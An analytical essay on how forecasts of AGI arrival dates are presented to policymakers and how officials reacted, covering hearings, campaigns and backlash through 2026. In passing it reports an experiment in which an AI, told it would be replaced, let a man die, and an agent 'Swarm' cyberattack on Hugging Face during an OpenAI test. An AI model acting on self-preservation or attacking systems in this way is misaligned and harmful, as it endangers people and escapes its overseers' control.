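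In the writer's account of the Y2K computer bug, programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people now remember the episode as a panic. People who warn of an AI disaster may likewise lose credibility if governments prevent it, whether or not they gave a date.

### Evidence from warnings and experiments

The critics fear what disaster researchers call "warning fatigue", in which the public stops responding to alerts. *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding* (2024) notes that false alarms can cause it. But a warning can also fail if it is so hedged that nobody acts on it. The same review describes how forecasters predicted Storm Daniel's landfall four days in advance, yet poor communication contributed to the heavy loss of life in Libya.

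The comparison with officials is loose because a coastal town may receive several storm warnings a year and quickly learn which to ignore, whereas a government waits years to find out whether an AGI forecast was right. Fatigue therefore seems a greater danger for a forecaster who announces a new imminent date every year than for one who is wrong once.

One experiment has tested how people respond to different AI dates. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to the abstract UC Merced (2025) published. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but hardly changed support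 for retraining programmes or a universal basic income. ScienceBlog, however, reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about job loss than the nearer ones, perhaps because the nearer dates were harder to believe.

This finding weakens the case for using an early date to create urgency. But it doesn't test the credibility argument, because Menon and Zhang measured reactions before any date had passed. Their respondents were also members of the public reading about jobs in early 2024, when AI could do much less. A minister who hears a forecast from a trusted adviser and can ask questions might respond differently.

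### The risk of looking complacent

Hedgers can lose credibility too. If AGI arrives in 2027 in the example above, the listener's trust in the sceptic who gave it a 3% chance falls from 50% to 9%. Trust in the forecaster who gave a flat date falls by the same amount if AGI doesn't arrive by then. The forecaster who said 30% avoids both losses. By this arithmetic, forecasters protect their credibility better by giving a probability like 30% than by giving a flat date or a reassuring "probably not for decades".

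Experts have already made forecasts that were too cautious. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one the following year. A 30% forecast allows for that outcome, but an official who had heard it as "unlikely before 2040" would have reason to feel misled.

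In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) wrote that researchers reacting against hype had made false or misleading claims about the limits of the best language systems. Bowman argued that this damaged the field's credibility, weakened its influence over systems that were already doing harm, and left people less able to prepare for larger effects later.

A government that prepares too early wastes some money and will trust its advisers less, but one that prepares too late may have no second chance, and its advisers' reputations will then matter very little.

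### Leaving the date out

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed, thinks advocates should talk about timelines much less. On this view, the risk has been too high and too close for years, and a good proposal shouldn't depend on every new forecast. Timelines frighten newcomers without helping them act, and lead listeners to quibble over the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. They also lead some people to abandon projects that would be most useful in 2029 and spend a few months looking for something faster, which is usually worse.

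One objection is that people who have followed AI for years forget how few others share their expectations. Forecasts with some empirical basis have brought AGI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise be working on something else. Timeline models also sometimes give later dates than people inside AI companies do, so a forecast can calm people as well as alarm them.

A pause is also a poor example of a request that needs no date, because it would require such large sacrifices that an official will ask how soon the danger might arrive. Leaving out the date works better for Clark's "no regret" measures and for risks that AI systems already pose.

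An adviser who gives no date may still be held to one that turns out wrong. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give timelines, but a critic inferred from his bet about 2030, and from a tweet suggesting that today's children might not live to see kindergarten, that he expected catastrophe around 2028 to 2030. Listeners will infer a date from an urgent tone, but an adviser who states a range at least chooses which dates they hear.

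### Giving the whole range

Supporters of "broad timelines" want forecasters to present the whole distribution instead of siding with short or long timelines. Their best example is Kokotajlo's own forecast from early 2026, before he moved to earlier dates. Its most likely year was 2028 and its median was 2030, with a 10% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Giving only the median, "four years", would be accurate, but almost everyone would take it to mean "three to five".

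The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Dividing the forecast by term makes it directly useful to officials, because a law passed now would take effect under one president and might be tested under another.

A philosopher who favours this approach has a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The interval is so wide that an official might conclude that nobody knows and do nothing, or pick the most convenient year. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for more certainty is no better, because it probably won't come until very late.

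Explaining all this to someone who doesn't think in distributions is still a problem. One suggestion is to say that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another is to give the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities report admitted students' test scores. The first is probably better for a minister and the second for the minister's staff.

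One critic accepts the wide distribution but thinks most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on short timelines. The critic gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The critic argues that early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that work aimed at it usually remains useful if AGI comes later. The reply is that some valuable projects need years. If a book takes five years to have an effect, and the chance of transformative AI within that time is one in five, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Both positions are compatible with giving officials the full range of dates, since the dispute is about how to divide effort across it.

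### Measures that suit any date

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case they don't.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, took a similar approach in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP found some empirical support for the claim that full automation was close, but did not base its case on a particular year. It looked for measures that Clark would call "no regret", and ruled out any that would penalise the more cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that could be misused.

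The resulting 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, legal protection for whistleblowers, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and research into technology for verifying an international agreement. IFP also wants the testing centre to draw up guidelines that include if-then commitments, as Toner recommended in 2024.

Some of the listed measures are controversial. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, for example, are intended to extend the American lead, and someone who fears a race with China might see them as a drawback whenever AGI arrives. Much of the list would also do little if AGI arrived in 2027, because Congress would have to pass several of the measures and a fully verifiable data centre takes time to build. Three months later, Mowshowitz wrote that he had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence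 likely to go well if someone built it that soon.

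## How policymakers have reacted

Several officials have read or repeated forecasts of short AGI timelines, but it is hard to find one who acted because of a forecast date. Paying attention to a forecast, believing it, and acting on it are easy to confuse. A forecast date caused an action only if the official heard it first and would not have acted the same way without it, and a general fear of AI or of China could lead an official to propose the same bill.

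### A vice president reads *AI 2027*

On 15 May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about his scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). The following week Douthat released an interview with Vice President JD Vance, which RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) describes as covering deportations, tariffs and religion. AI was a side topic, but Vance volunteered that he had read the paper by "the guy" Douthat had interviewed. This is the best evidence that a short forecast reached the top of the US government.

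*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an online critique, quotes Vance as saying "I don't know" about whether the United States could pause. That remark doesn't show whether he expected AGI in 2027.

The paper also can't have been the source of Vance's worry about China. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he warned other countries against relying on authoritarian governments for technology. His "I don't know" in the interview is, if anything, softer than his position in Paris. The paper may have contributed to that change, but one interview isn't enough evidence to establish it.

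### The June 2025 hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses on why the United States should lead in AI. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows what members said before they heard a date for AGI and what they asked afterwards, which makes it unusually helpful for judging whether hearing the date affected them.

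Jack Clark of Anthropic described powerful AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" and said it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Later in the session, Representative Darin LaHood asked him about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws and whether there was a middle ground. Clark replied that Congress needed a federal framework because Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months. He added, "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive." Within one morning, Clark himself had gone from a hedged statement to something close to a flat date.

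Clark gave no probability either time. Before AI progress sped up in 2026, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, using its own more precise definition. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction. A member who heard only Clark could not have known that other well-informed people thought his date very unlikely.

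Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, took AGI seriously. He played a clip from *The Matrix*, called it a nightmare scenario that should wake Congress up, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He said this in his opening statement, before Clark testified, so the testimony can't have prompted it. He mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark, which might have influenced him, though the story he recalled from it was about Claude guessing what Clark had left out of his diary.

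The first four members to ask questions wanted to know about Chinese chatbots, chip smuggling, immigration, propaganda and state laws. None asked Clark why he expected powerful AI so soon. Krishnamoorthi did press him about an experiment in which an AI, told that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, let Kyle die. Clark confirmed the result and said Anthropic had set up extreme circumstances to produce it.

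Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, told the committee that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, though he mentioned a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come before anyone was ready. He asked for a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in weapons. He also proposed a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Like Toner's if-then commitments, this proposal lets officials prepare without agreeing on a year. Beall and Clark both wanted more federal testing, though only Clark gave a date for AGI.

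### Officials who adopted a short timeline

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went further than Vance and repeated a forecast as her own. In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, she said the Commission had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected this in 2026. She used the change to argue for a budget that could respond quickly to events. Scientists later asked her in an open letter to retract the claim, which they regarded as company marketing.

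Her date was earlier than Kokotajlo's own median at the time, although "approach human reasoning" is a much looser milestone than AGI. She could therefore defend it today by pointing to the mathematics that AI systems did in 2026, while the scientists could reply that AI still hasn't replaced most workers. The forecast clearly shaped what she said, but it's doubtful that it shaped the budget, since a government can want a flexible budget for many other reasons.

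The response that looks most like action came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The proposal resembles the national effort that Aschenbrenner expected. *Situational Awareness* plausibly had some influence, but the resemblance and the timing don't establish it. Congress created the commission to study the security consequences of economic relations with China, so its members had reason to favour a race regardless of when they expected AGI. The recommendation was also only advice, and Congress would have had to fund the programme.

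### Rejection before the deadline

Officials began rejecting short AGI forecasts well before the predicted year ended. Critics of giving policymakers a single year without caveats expect the forecasts to lose credibility later, when that year ends without AGI.

In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, posted that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had predicted a single leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas the leading models were performing about equally well. Because his argument was about how AI progress would unfold, Sacks could make it 16 months before 2027 began.

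The larger backlash came in November 2025, when Kokotajlo posted that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, objected to the title "AI 2027". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, described Krishnan as feeling he had been "sold a bill of goods". That is Marcus's phrase, and Krishnan may have put it more mildly.

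This is the clearest case of a forecaster losing credibility with a named official. Krishnan was complaining about an honest revision, made publicly more than two years before the end of 2027. Complaints like this give forecasters a bad incentive to keep quiet when their timelines lengthen, since doing so would have avoided the criticism, at least for a while. A title without a year would have removed that incentive, as would a forecast that officials had understood as a range from the start.

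Marcus wrote that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea without sound analysis behind it, and that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". He suspected that the White House took its cues from podcasts whose hosts had embraced *AI 2027* and wouldn't let him reply.

The claim about policy is weak. Sacks had rejected the fast-takeoff story three months earlier, while working on that policy. American officials also had reasons to race that didn't depend on AGI. At the June hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and justified export controls by citing smuggled chips, stolen technology and Chinese military use. He gave no date for AGI in his opening statement.

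The claim about AGI was also overconfident. In early 2026, Kokotajlo still forecast a 28% chance of AGI within Trump's term, and his group has since moved to much earlier dates. Marcus had a stronger case in his original criticism, that a story like *AI 2027* could happen but very probably would not.

In September 2026, Trump used a failed climate deadline to dismiss AI warnings. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). A week later he wrote that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also promised to encourage "SUPER INTELLIGENCE" and keep the lead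 over China. But he said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to".

The twelve years probably come from a 2018 UN climate report, which found that emissions would have to fall steeply by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Trump turned this deadline for action into a prediction that everyone would be dead, and he treated that prediction as having already failed, though 2030 hasn't arrived.

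This supports the critics' fear that one group's predicted date can damage another group's warning. But it also suggests AI forecasters can't protect themselves by hedging alone. Trump didn't mention *AI 2027*, and a president willing to blame AI researchers for a climate slogan could have found some other failed prediction to cite. His other objections had nothing to do with timing. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation. Trump also worried that restraint would stifle growth.

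### A campaign that names no date

The UK offers some evidence of what advocates can achieve without naming a year. In late 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, began asking UK parliamentarians to sign a short public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites the scientists and company heads who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it gives no timeline.

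Staff and MPs who saw the draft warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez, who leads the briefings, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. About three-quarters of the sample sat in the Commons or the Lords, and the others in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

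Politicians deciding whether to sign seem to have cared a good deal about who else had signed. In the May 2025 edition, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, about one briefing in three had won support, which implies roughly 23 supporters. The next 70 briefings coincided with at least 77 more, or over one new supporter per briefing, though some of these people had presumably heard the case earlier and signed late. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 names, supporters introduced their colleagues, constituents wrote to their MPs, and some lawmakers got involved without any contact from ControlAI.

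She also credits outside events. Sexualised deepfakes had made harm from AI a live political issue, and visible progress in AI made the subject feel immediate. Short timelines are meant to create a similar sense of immediacy, but the parliamentarians could see this progress for themselves.

Two of García Martínez's lessons apply to presenting a forecast. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". After that, she brought up concrete next steps much earlier. She also found that sounding sure makes little difference in Parliament, because everyone who wants something there sounds sure, and she advises advocates to be open about how certain they are of each claim.

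Signing a statement publicly declares a belief and carries little political risk for a backbencher, but there has been some action beyond signing. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026 that raised superintelligence, one of them on an international moratorium. In the Commons, 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment that would, for the first time in proposed UK legislation, recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. The Commons had not yet considered it when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared. ControlAI also credits its own work with leading to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

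The campaign shows that a large group of politicians will publicly endorse an alarming claim about AI that doesn't include a date. It doesn't prove that leaving out the date works better. Nobody ran the same campaign with "by 2027" in the statement, García Martínez may have discussed timing in the meetings, and lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more receptive than those who decline.

### What moved Congress in 2026

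American lawmakers became much more worried during 2026, and the reports of what worried them mostly concern things that AI systems had already done.

On 16 April members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands". Maxwell Frost, also a Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible rules and imagined the result: "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire". Robert Atkinson, a panellist from a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill anyone in the room but still wanted serious federal money for safety research.

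The account contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive. Frost, the only member who gave a time frame, said ten years and evidently found that soon enough to be alarming. Many of those present were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it seemed able to break into the systems of banks and government agencies.

The next shock came when an OpenAI test set off an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About a thousand AI agents that called themselves the "Swarm" carried out the attack. Republican senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links Congress's focus on AI to such attacks.

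Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

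The briefing can't have given Sanders the idea, because IAPP mentioned reports of the planned bill the week before the briefing. Earlier forecasts may have influenced him, but a permanent ban makes sense to its supporters whether superintelligence is two or twenty years away. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also places the bill amid calls from industry and government for a pause, so Sanders had many other reasons to propose it.

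Kokotajlo got his own hearing on 30 September before a Senate subcommittee, chaired by Hawley, that formally covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He was invited ten months after the backlash over his revised dates, so the revision hadn't made him unwelcome in Congress, whatever the White House thought of him. The Hugging Face attack had probably improved his standing more than any forecast could have.

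Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told senators that full automation of AI research could happen "any year now" and that he would guess "about 50% chance by end of 2028". This matches the forecast he published in August and shows that a hedged forecast can be given in a few seconds. He spent much more of his five minutes on the attack and on why developers may fail to notice misbehaviour in later models. He asked for far more transparency from the companies and wanted the government to make them use less of their computing power for AI research and development, perhaps 10%. Recent estimates put the share at about half for OpenAI and Anthropic.

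Hawley had sent his questions to OpenAI before the testimony, and the Sanders bill was a week old by then, so the testimony didn't prompt either. It may still influence legislation.

### Since the forecasts returned to 2027

Six weeks after that hearing, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher back to 2027, which made the senators' figure out of date. Someone who had written down "2028" would have needed a correction, but "any year now" still covered the new forecast, which is an advantage of giving a range.

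No official is known to have responded publicly to the new forecast, either to accept it or to cite the earlier slip against it. Krishnan's complaint would be an obvious one to revive. But the forecast was less than a month old at the start of December 2026, and officials who distrust it can wait to see whether events in 2027 prove them right.
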